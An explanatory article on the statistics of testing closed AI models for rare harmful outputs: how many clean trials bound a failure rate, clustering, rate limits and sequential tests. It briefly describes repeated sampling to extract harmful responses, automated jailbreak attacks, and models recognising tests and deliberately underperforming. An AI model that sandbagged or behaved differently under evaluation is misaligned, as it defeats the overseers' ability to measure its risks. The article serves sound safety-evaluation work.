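# Testing closed AI models for rare failures from outside: sample sizes, costs, rate limits and account rules

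## Why rare failures are hard to find from outside

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply, called the response. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the company that developed the model runs it on its own computers and sells access, and outsiders cannot download the model or look inside. Outsiders who want to know how it behaves have to send it prompts and read the responses.

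Testing from outside works well for common failures. If a model gives out dangerous instructions once in twenty requests, an afternoon of testing will show it. Safety training has made such failures much less frequent, and those that remain may occur once in ten thousand responses, or once in a million. The failure can be anything harmful, such as directions for making a toxic gas or an unauthorised action by a model that has control of a computer. The failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated set of prompts and conditions, produces the behaviour. Until the next section, a trial can mean one response. To show that a failure rate is very low, a tester needs a very large number of trials, and an outsider can run only a limited number.

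### The same prompt can pass and then fail

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. If a prompt asks for something harmful and the openings that lead to a refusal have a combined probability of 99.99 percent, then on average one response in ten thousand will start some other way. That response may go on to give the user what they asked for.

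A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 1, the software samples each token according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same response every time. Greedy testing is quick, but it covers only one of the possible responses to each prompt, so the tester learns almost nothing about the unlikely ones.

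Testing a model with one response per request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes fail on. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models that anyone can download. They used 313 plainly harmful requests from a public test set, with no tricks added to get around the models' safety training. They collected one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 responses to each at temperature 1, and scored them all with an automatic grader. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6 percent of the requests with the greedy response, but after 10,000 responses it had failed at least once on 74.0 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6 to 63.9 percent, Phi-4 from 1.0 to 27.1, Olmo-3-7B from 0.3 to 17.9, and Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, from 16.6 to 99.5. The models' safety ranking also depended on the number of responses.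 Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first but less safe after about a thousand responses per request.

The 74.0 percent figure is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000, whether they drew one or 5,000. It doesn't measure how often each request drew a harmful response, and the typical response to these requests may still have been a refusal. The remaining 26 percent of requests could also draw harmful responses. If a request draws one in every 10,000 tries on average, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 10,000.

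Grader errors may also account for some of the increase. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of safe requests as failed if each received 10,000 responses. Such errors cannot explain all of the increase, because the same grader flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarms on that model fell evenly across requests, they must have been rarer than one in 10,000. The models tested are also far smaller than the closed ones that companies sell, whose failure rates may be quite different. But any model that draws its responses at random, including a closed one, can refuse a request a thousand times and then fail on it.

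In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to that prompt shows a given behaviour. Each response either shows the behaviour or does not, but the elicitation probability can take any value from 0 to 1. They found many prompts for which it was above zero but below one percent.

A test's result therefore depends on chance twice, in the choice of prompt and in the sampling of the response. The failure rate over a set of prompts is the average of their elicitation probabilities, and very different models can have the same average. In one model, every prompt might have an elicitation probability of one in a million. In another, one prompt in a thousand might have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, while the others never produce a failure. Both models have a failure rate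 of one in a million. But if a tester picked one prompt at random and sent it to the second model a million times, there would be a 999 in 1,000 chance that the prompt was a harmless one, and the tester would learn nothing about the others.

Real models are probably closer to the second case. Jones and colleagues report that risk is often concentrated in the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A tester has to cover many prompts as well as many responses, and no one can list all the prompts users will write.

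### Why a rate of one in a million matters

At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that produces a million responses a day will produce about one failure a day, and a service that produces a billion will produce about a thousand. The number of failures to expect is the rate multiplied by the number of responses, *np*. The chance of seeing at least one is a different quantity. If the trials are independent, each passes with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of one in a million this gives:

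| Responses | Failures to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The two columns, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one, are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues treat them as equal in a footnote on this case, a million queries with a failure rate of one in a million. That is a fair approximation only when the expected number is far below one. Here the expected number is one failure a day, but about 37% of days will have none.

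A test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of prompts, according to Jones and colleagues. The first row of the table therefore shows a typical tester's situation, and the last row shows a large service's. A model can pass a small trial with real users and still fail regularly after release, even if later users ask the same sort of thing as the early ones.

The last row is realistic. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, as reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. The 2025 figure is roughly 29,000 prompts a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

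The total today is very likely higher. The same United Nations University article gives over 700 million weekly users for July 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion people using ChatGPT. People also write more as they get used to the service. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50 percent more messages a day, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

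None of this includes traffic from software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. In a 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI put that traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 21.6 trillion a day. OpenAI did not give the number of requests, but if the average request used 10,000 tokens, counting both input and output, there would be about 2 billion requests a day.

At 2.5 billion responses a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 2,500 failures a day, or one every 35 seconds. That calculation applies the rate to every request, but a rate measured on dangerous requests applies only to those. Most use is mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, looking for information and writing make up nearly 80 percent of conversations. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks for something dangerous. That would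 be 250,000 messages a day, and if one in a million of them got a harmful response, there would be one failure every four days.

One failure in four days is surely tolerable if the failure is a rude reply, but it may not be if the failure is working instructions for a weapon. Jones and colleagues have cases like the second in mind when they write that even a single failure can be catastrophic. A person who wants those instructions can also automate repeated attempts. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, sending it 10,000 times gives a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

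### What an outsider can see

Ordinary users type prompts into a chat window, but a tester who needs thousands of responses uses the API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to the model and receive its responses. Outsiders usually have no other access to a closed model.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access to a model into levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes before its answer, but can't see the computation that produced them. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as token probabilities or part of the model's internal activity. With white-box access, the tester can see and change the internals. The boundaries between levels are partly conventional.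 Charnock and colleagues count further training on the tester's own data as grey-box access, even though it changes the model, and count access as white-box only if the tester can also set the rule by which that training adjusts the model.

A black-box tester can estimate the probability of a failure only by counting how often it occurs, so measuring a failure that happens once in a million responses takes millions of responses. A tester who can read token probabilities may not need to observe the failure at all. If the harmful behaviour is one specific sentence, the tester can calculate its probability, however small, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

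Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of specific outputs, because that takes only a single pass through the model for each output. Repeated sampling came closer to what they wanted to know, but it was expensive. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they were testing, and even they looked for a way around that expense. Outsiders with black-box access are worse off because they often have to rely on repeated sampling.

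A company may also put filters in front of its model and behind it to stop certain prompts and responses, so an outsider who has only the commercial product tests the model and the filters together. Charnock and colleagues rightly count this as a drawback for measuring dangerous capabilities, since the filters can hide what the model is able to do. It is less clearly a drawback for measuring a failure rate, because users meet the same filters and the test measures what the public gets. But the tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked something, and learns little about what would happen if the company changed the filters.

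### Who does the testing, and how many queries they can send

Three kinds of tester appear throughout the literature. An independent researcher has no agreement with the developer beyond the ordinary terms of service or a research programme. A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with its developer, often before release. The third is the developer itself, which tests its own model with full access to it.

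Each tester has a query budget, the number of queries they can send. Money, rate limits, time and permission all restrict an outsider's budget.

Providers usually charge for API use by the token, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains for Anthropic's customers. Longer prompts and responses therefore reduce the number of trials a tester can run on a given budget.

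A rate limit is the provider's cap on requests or tokens per minute or per day for one account or organisation. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent testers who can use only the commercial product from getting statistically significant results. For example, a cap of 1,000 requests a minute allows at most 1.44 million requests a day and just over 10 million a week, which is about as many messages as ChatGPT received in six minutes at its 2025 volume.

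Contracted evaluators are especially short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent researchers have no such deadline, but developers may update or withdraw a model before they finish testing it. If the model changes during a long test, the responses from before and after the change cannot be combined into one sample of either version.

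A tester looking for harmful behaviour may have to send thousands of prompts that look like attempts at misuse. If the provider hasn't permitted this testing, it can suspend the account and end the test.

The tightest of these restrictions determines how many trials a researcher can run. More funding does not help if the provider has closed the researcher's account, and generous access from the developer does not help much if it lasts only a few days. Patience and skill alone cannot reduce the number of trials that plain sampling requires. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million at 95 percent confidence takes about three million independent trials with no failures, and ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Anyone planning or judging such a test therefore first needs to know what a given number of trials can show about a given failure rate.

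## Defining the failure and what counts as one trial

Before sending any requests, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, which prompts and which system the claim covers, and what counts as one trial. Two careful testers who decide differently can report failure rates for the same model that are a thousand times apart. Three million trials without a failure could be requests from three million different people or one request sent three million times, and the second is much weaker evidence about how a model treats the public.

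The tester should write these decisions down before seeing any responses. Otherwise they may be tempted to change the definition to exclude an awkward response.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose the claim is that a model almost never explains how to make chlorine gas. Jones and colleagues tested Claude models on 19 dangerous substances, including this one, and measured failure in several ways. One was the probability of a single fixed sentence containing the instructions. Another was whether a sampled response contained a keyword, which for chlorine gas was "bleach". The first measure misses correct instructions in any other wording, and the second counts a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners as a failure.

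Most tests rely on a grader, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues used a program that scored each response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. If they had counted scores of 0.5 and above, they would have found at least as many failures in the same responses, and probably more. Graders also make mistakes. If a grader misses half of the real failures, the true failure rate could be twice as high as a clean result suggests.

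Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule, the sampling and how the tester tries to draw out the behaviour, as well as on the model. Changing any of the first three changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

If a broad definition includes every failure that a narrow one does, a test that finds no failures under the broad definition also finds none under the narrow one, but not vice versa. However, a broad definition also counts responses that would harm nobody. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports an attack on one leading model with an apparent jailbreak rate of 40 percent, meaning the rate at which prompts got around the model's safeguards, that yielded nothing an attacker could act on. The metric gave credit for responses that looked compliant, whether or not they were useful.

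Testers have no common standard to follow. When Anthropic proposed a way to rate jailbreaks in 2026, it noted that there was no agreed framework for describing their severity.

### Which system, with which settings

A model's name does not fully identify what is being tested. A consumer app usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before the user's messages, while testers using the API often start without one. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other viewpoints 60.2 percent of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and that this was well above its rate through the API. A system prompt that changes how often a common behaviour occurs can presumably change how often a rare failure occurs too.

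The instructions may even vary from prompt to prompt. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from 2024, describes automated checks for violations of the company's usage rules. When the checks flagged a prompt, the model received an extra instruction to respond more cautiously. Anyone who sent that system a mixture of prompts was testing the model with the extra instruction on some and without it on others, and couldn't necessarily tell which.

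Temperature also affects the failure rate, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) collected 100 responses to each prompt at each of several temperatures. The failure rate was about 5.5 percent at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. These figures pool all the prompts, so the 5.5 percent may come from a few prompts that failed nearly every time or from many that failed occasionally. They also count responses that only failed to refuse, which is a broad definition of failure.

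Other people can check a claim about a model only if it states the model version, the route (API or app), the system prompt, the temperature and the source of the prompts. An outsider testing a consumer app may be unable to find out all of these, and can then report only how the app behaved on the dates of the test.

### One model, several failure rates

If 10 out of every 10,000 prompts sent to a model have an elicitation probability of 1 percent, and the rest never produce a failure, the failure rate in ordinary use is one in 100,000 responses. But an attacker who finds one of those ten prompts and sends it to the same model 300 times has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful response.

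Which rate to measure depends on the harm. For rude replies, the relevant figure is the rate per response in ordinary use, because it determines how many people receive one. A company that has built one fixed prompt into its product needs the elicitation probability of that prompt. For weapon instructions, the most relevant figure is the success rate of a determined campaign, which also depends on the attacker's skill at finding risky prompts.

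Jones and colleagues use three other quantities that are easy to confuse with these. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* prompts gets one response, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the elicitation probabilities. If ten of 10,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 percent and the rest have zero, the worst-query risk is 1 percent, the behaviour frequency above a threshold of 0.5 percent is one in 1,000, and the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent.

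The repeated-sampling experiment of Angell and colleagues measured another quantity, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 responses. For the largest commercial models, the experiment gives reason to distrust tests with one response per prompt, but little more. Its five models were small and answered directly, without the intermediate reasoning that many current models write first, and each conversation consisted of a single request. Reasoning and filters may make harmful responses far rarer in a commercial product, and long conversations may make them more common. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that leading models still fail under pressure. An automated attacker obtained hundreds of harmful responses from each of three recent Claude models, and at least four of five AI judges confirmed each response.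 But the attacker was searching for weaknesses, so these results can't be compared with the figures for plain requests.

### Counting prompts or counting responses

A tester who sends each prompt several times has to say whether each prompt or each response counts as one trial. Kaur shows what goes wrong otherwise, using the model card (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. According to Kaur, the card describes a test on 328 prompts. For four of them, Claude 2 produced a response that counted as more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 4 out of 328, or 1.2 percent, and Kaur calculates a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

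However, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it. If one harmful response out of five was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. If the grader scored the five responses together, even that range is uncertain. Kaur adds that one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, so harmful responses seem to have come in clusters.

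Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2*, described the model as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. That description would fit a drop from eight flagged prompts to four or a drop from two harmful responses per million to one per million.

### How much related trials are worth

Five responses to one prompt usually tell a tester less than one response to each of five different prompts, because prompts differ in how risky they are. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

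design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of trials in a cluster, such as the responses to one prompt or the prompts written from one template. The intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike the results in one cluster are than results from different clusters. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if the results within each cluster are identical. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information.

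In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so a test with 1,000 prompts gives about as much information as one with 294 independent prompts.

When the cluster is a set of responses to one prompt, *ρ* equals the variance of the elicitation probabilities across prompts, divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their average. For rare failures *ρ* is often very small, but even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of trials when the clusters are large. The two models discussed earlier both fail once in a million responses. If every prompt is equally risky, *ρ* is 0 and a million responses to a single prompt count as a million trials. If all the risk lies in one prompt in a thousand, *ρ* is about 0.001, the design effect is about 1,000, and the same million responses count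 as about 1,000 trials.

So extra responses to the same prompts soon stop helping. The table uses Angell and colleagues' 313 requests and an assumed correlation of 0.1, which is an illustration and not their measurement.

| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 1 | 313 |
| 10 | 3,130 | 1.9 | 1,647 |
| 100 | 31,300 | 10.9 | 2,872 |
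| 10,000 | 3,130,000 | 1,000.9 | 3,127 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by *ρ*, and here that limit is 3,130. To get past it, the tester needs more prompts. At temperature 0, if the system gives the same response every time, *ρ* is 1 and a hundred repeats of a prompt count as one trial.

This discount applies when the claim is about a wider set of prompts from which the tester drew the 313. If the claim covers only those 313, and each received the same number of responses, each of the 3.13 million responses counts as a full trial. If no response showed the failure, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the average elicitation probability of those prompts is below about one in a million. The result would be much weaker evidence about any prompt outside the 313.

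Kaur warns that the design effect is an approximation, and that putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials gives only a rough answer. A more careful method, the beta-binomial model, lets the failure probability vary between clusters. Either way, clustering makes an unsafe model more likely to pass.

If no trial failed, every result is identical, so the data can't show whether failures would have come in clusters. The tester has to estimate *ρ* some other way, perhaps from an older model that failed more often or with a looser definition of failure, but *ρ* may be different in those cases.

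### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

A skilled attacker reads each response before writing the next prompt, so one wrong idea at the start may spoil all the prompts that follow. Kaur therefore counts a hundred consecutive prompts that fail to break the model as one trial. The tester has learned that this attacker, with this much effort, did not succeed on this occasion. A second trial means starting again with a different attacker or random seed and carrying nothing over.

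Counting the prompts would make the sample look a hundred times larger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse these statistics to their own advantage.

The same reasoning applies to a model that carries out tasks with software tools. It may take hundreds of steps in one run, each depending on the last, so the whole run is the natural trial. A long conversation is also naturally one trial, since each reply depends on the earlier ones.

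Campaigns are expensive, but each one can provide far more evidence than a single prompt. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable (90 percent) as if it is unsafe (10 percent). If the campaign instead succeeded against acceptable models 85 percent of the time, five failures in a row would be only about 7.6 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, which is weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case.

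A tester has to try a campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability to learn how good the campaign is. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but rarely report how often their campaigns succeed against them. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a campaign found no failures because the model is safe or because the attacker was weak.

If none of 60 independent attack campaigns succeeds, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that this kind of attacker succeeds less than about 5 percent of the time. A more skilled attacker, or the same one given ten times as long, might succeed much more often.

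### From the test prompts to real use

If a model gives a harmful response to every dangerous request in Welsh and to none in English, a million trials in English will find no failures and put no limit on the failure rate in Welsh. Kaur makes the general argument that a failure can be confined to prompts that hardly ever occur in the test but make up nearly all of real use, so a clean test alone cannot bound the failure rate in use.

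Applying test results to real use requires an assumption about how the two are related. The simplest, which Jones and colleagues make for their forecasts, is that both contain the same kinds of prompts in the same proportions. They note that data from a trial with real users can reduce the mismatch between the two, but doesn't account for changes in what people ask over time.

The tester can make a weaker assumption, that no kind of prompt is more than 100 times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use is then at most 100 times the rate in the test, so a result that rules out a failure rate of one in a million for the test rules out one in 10,000 for real use. Alternatively, the tester can assume that the test prompts are at least as likely to cause a failure as the prompts people actually send. This is reasonable for outright requests for weapon instructions, but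 much less so for flattery or made-up facts, which an innocent question can easily cause.

Public test sets look quite unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real prompts from ordinary users in a public collection of conversations. On two measures of similarity, prompts in the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real prompts. But a test set of dangerous requests is supposed to differ from ordinary prompts, and it may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur could not check this because there is apparently no large public collection of real attacks.

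A failure rate measured on one wording of a request may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to deceive the target model. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful response to one request, which asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, about once in eight million tries. The worst of its 25 rewrites, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, had a 28 percent chance of eliciting a harmful response. A tester who sent the original three million times would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no harmful responses.

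That rewrite was the most harmful of 25, so a typical rewording would presumably matter less. The eight-million figure rests on an indirect method that uses access to the model's internals, because no one could feasibly check it by counting. Still, the example shows that a tester can't tell how correlated two prompts are from how similar they look, so sending several wordings of each request is an easy precaution.

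### Models that recognise tests, and models that change

Even a test with realistic prompts can give misleading results if the model responds differently to tests. Here, a model "recognises" a test if its responses depend on features that distinguish tests from ordinary use, such as a bare request with no context or an obviously made-up company. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

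Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of trials as tests and behaves safely in all of those. Out of a million trials, only the other 10,000 provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises every trial, the tester gets no such evidence, and running more trials of the same kind won't help. The tester has to make the prompts look more like real use, with no sure way of knowing when they look real enough. For the same reason, the trial campaigns described earlier may work well on a model that doesn't recognise tests and then find nothing in one that does.

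*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes making narrower safety claims from tests that a model may recognise. It also points out that if the methods are published, a developer who knows which cues an audit relies on can train the model so that the audit no longer detects that it behaves differently in tests, even though it still does. Much of the public evidence on test recognition comes from developers, who choose what to release.

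The system may also change during the test. Suppose a tester collects two million trials without a failure, but the developer updates the model halfway through. The tester has only a million trials of the current version, so the upper bound on that version's failure rate is twice as high as planned. If nobody notices the update, the tester will report a bound that is too low. The same thing happens if the provider adds a filter, changes the system prompt, or starts treating the tester's account more cautiously after a run of alarming prompts.

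To reduce the risk of the model changing during the test, the tester can request a fixed, dated version, where the provider offers one, instead of a general name that always leads to the latest version. Sending the prompts in random order keeps an update from falling between one kind of prompt and another. The tester can also resend a few control prompts throughout the test, chosen because they produce some harmless behaviour perhaps half the time, and watch for a shift in that rate. Control prompts will catch a large change in the system, but a rare failure could become ten times more common without affecting their results.

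## Calculating how many clean trials rule out a failure rate

Once a tester has defined a failure and a trial, they can work out the sample size with a short calculation. It assumes that the trials are independent and share one failure rate, *p*. Related trials provide less information, so a test that uses them needs more trials.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

The chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as the failure rate rises. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to 5 percent:

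(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the exact bound. The short version comes from taking natural logarithms of the first line, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons much the same derivation and recommend 3/*n* for series of more than 30 patients. Even with 20 patients, the rule gives 15 percent where the exact bound is 14. The rule is always slightly too high, but the difference is negligible with thousands of trials.

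Doctors know the rule of three from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit one of its examples, a radiology contrast agent. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8 percent, twelve times the old rate. If the two agents were equally risky, the chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients would have been 78 percent.

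To plan a test, the tester solves the formula for *n*, which gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. Public test sets are too small to rule out rare failures, as the last column of the table shows. It gives the chance that a model with the stated failure rate would produce no failures on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, 95% confidence | Clean trials needed, 99% confidence | Chance of passing 520 trials anyway |
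|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 94.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | 99.95% |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent requires only about 50 percent more trials. Kaur reviewed eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A run through that set with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of one in 701 at 95 percent confidence.

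A tester who makes several claims at once needs more confidence in each. To be 95 percent sure that all 19 bounds hold, one for each dangerous substance in Jones and colleagues' tests, a tester needs about 5.9/*p* clean trials per substance instead of 3/*p*.

The exact bound comes from a general method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For a test with *k* failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5 percent. "Exact" means that the bound falls below the true rate in at most 5 percent of tests, whatever the true rate is. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators require exact intervals for this reason, but the intervals are usually somewhat wider than they need to be.

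The interval in most textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is useless when no trials fail. The observed rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the formula puts the failure rate at exactly zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns clinical researchers that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur.

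Researchers already use Clopper-Pearson intervals on language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing sets of prompts and drawing independent samples from them, so that the intervals are valid. Its main findings concern very common failures, such as a vision model that gave wrong or unsafe answers at least 90 percent of the time in scenarios with a right turn in the rain. A tester can establish a rate that high with 29 trials if all of them fail, which can be far fewer than it takes to show that failures are rare.

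Software often prints a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent error at each end. After a clean test, its upper end is about 3.7/*n*, so two people can report different "95 percent" bounds from the same data.

The formula is also easy to get wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) includes a letter in which Browne gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.95^(1/*n*), an error that the reply corrects. A tester who used Browne's version would report a bound 58 times too low.

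### What the 5 percent refers to

A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The chance that a model which has passed is below the limit also depends on how likely a low rate was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

The 3 in 3/*n* is a limit on the average number of failures in *n* trials, so it is also a misreading to take it as the most failures to expect in the next *n* trials. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) describes this extension of the rule as incorrect. If the true rate is 3/*n*, the next *n* trials will contain three failures on average, with a 35 percent chance of more than three.

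### When a trial fails

Planning for a clean run is risky because a model whose failure rate is below the one being tested can easily still fail at least once. For example, if the tester wants to rule out a rate of one in 100,000 and the model's true rate is half that, the chance of 299,572 clean trials is only 22 percent.

The tester can improve the odds by allowing a few failures and collecting more trials. Allowing one failure requires about 4.74/*p* trials, and allowing two requires about 6.30/*p*. These numbers come from the same Clopper-Pearson condition, with the chance of *k* or fewer failures set to 5 percent.

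| Failures allowed | Trials needed | For 1 in 100,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | If it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/*p* | 775,000 | 46% | 99% |

Even with three failures allowed, a model whose failure rate is half the limit fails the test more often than it passes. A tester who expects a clean result should therefore set the limit well above the rate they think the model has. If the model's rate is a tenth of the limit, allowing one failure is probably worth the extra trials, because it cuts the chance of wrongly failing the model from 26 percent to 8 percent.

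For some harms, one confirmed failure is enough to fail the model, even if the upper bound on its failure rate is still acceptable.

### Looking at the results along the way

These numbers hold only if the tester chose the number of trials and the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose the tester planned for no failures in 3/*p* trials, saw one, and then extended the run to 4.74/*p* trials, the length that allows one failure. A model exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. If the tester is willing to extend the run again for a second failure, the total is 9.4 percent.

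Restarting the count after a failure is worse. If a tester blames each failure on a glitch and starts over, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets another 5 percent chance of passing each time. After 14 attempts, it is more likely than not to have passed.

A tester can safely decide when to stop during the run only if every trial so far has been clean and they would have claimed nothing after a failure. They can then report the bound for the trials completed. That bound can be below the true failure rate *p* only if the run stayed clean for more than 3/*p* trials, and the chance of that is 5 percent however often the tester checks the results.

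A tester who wants to continue after a failure and still choose when to stop needs a sequential method, whose guarantee holds whenever the test ends. For ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar (2026) stress in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that several common error bounds are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Their tool therefore uses bounds that hold throughout the test.

A simple method of this kind is a one-sided form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. The tester chooses a failure rate to rule out, *p*₀, and a lower rate that the model might plausibly have, *p*₁. The tester then keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each clean trial, the tester multiplies the score by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀), which is slightly more than 1, and after each failure by *p*₁/*p*₀. If the score reaches 20, the tester stops and claims that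 the failure rate is below *p*₀.

On average, each trial leaves the score unchanged if the model's failure rate is exactly *p*₀ and lowers it if the rate is higher. A score that starts at 1, cannot go below zero and does not rise on average has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the chance of passing a model whose failure rate is at or above *p*₀ is at most 5 percent, even if the tester checks the score after every response.

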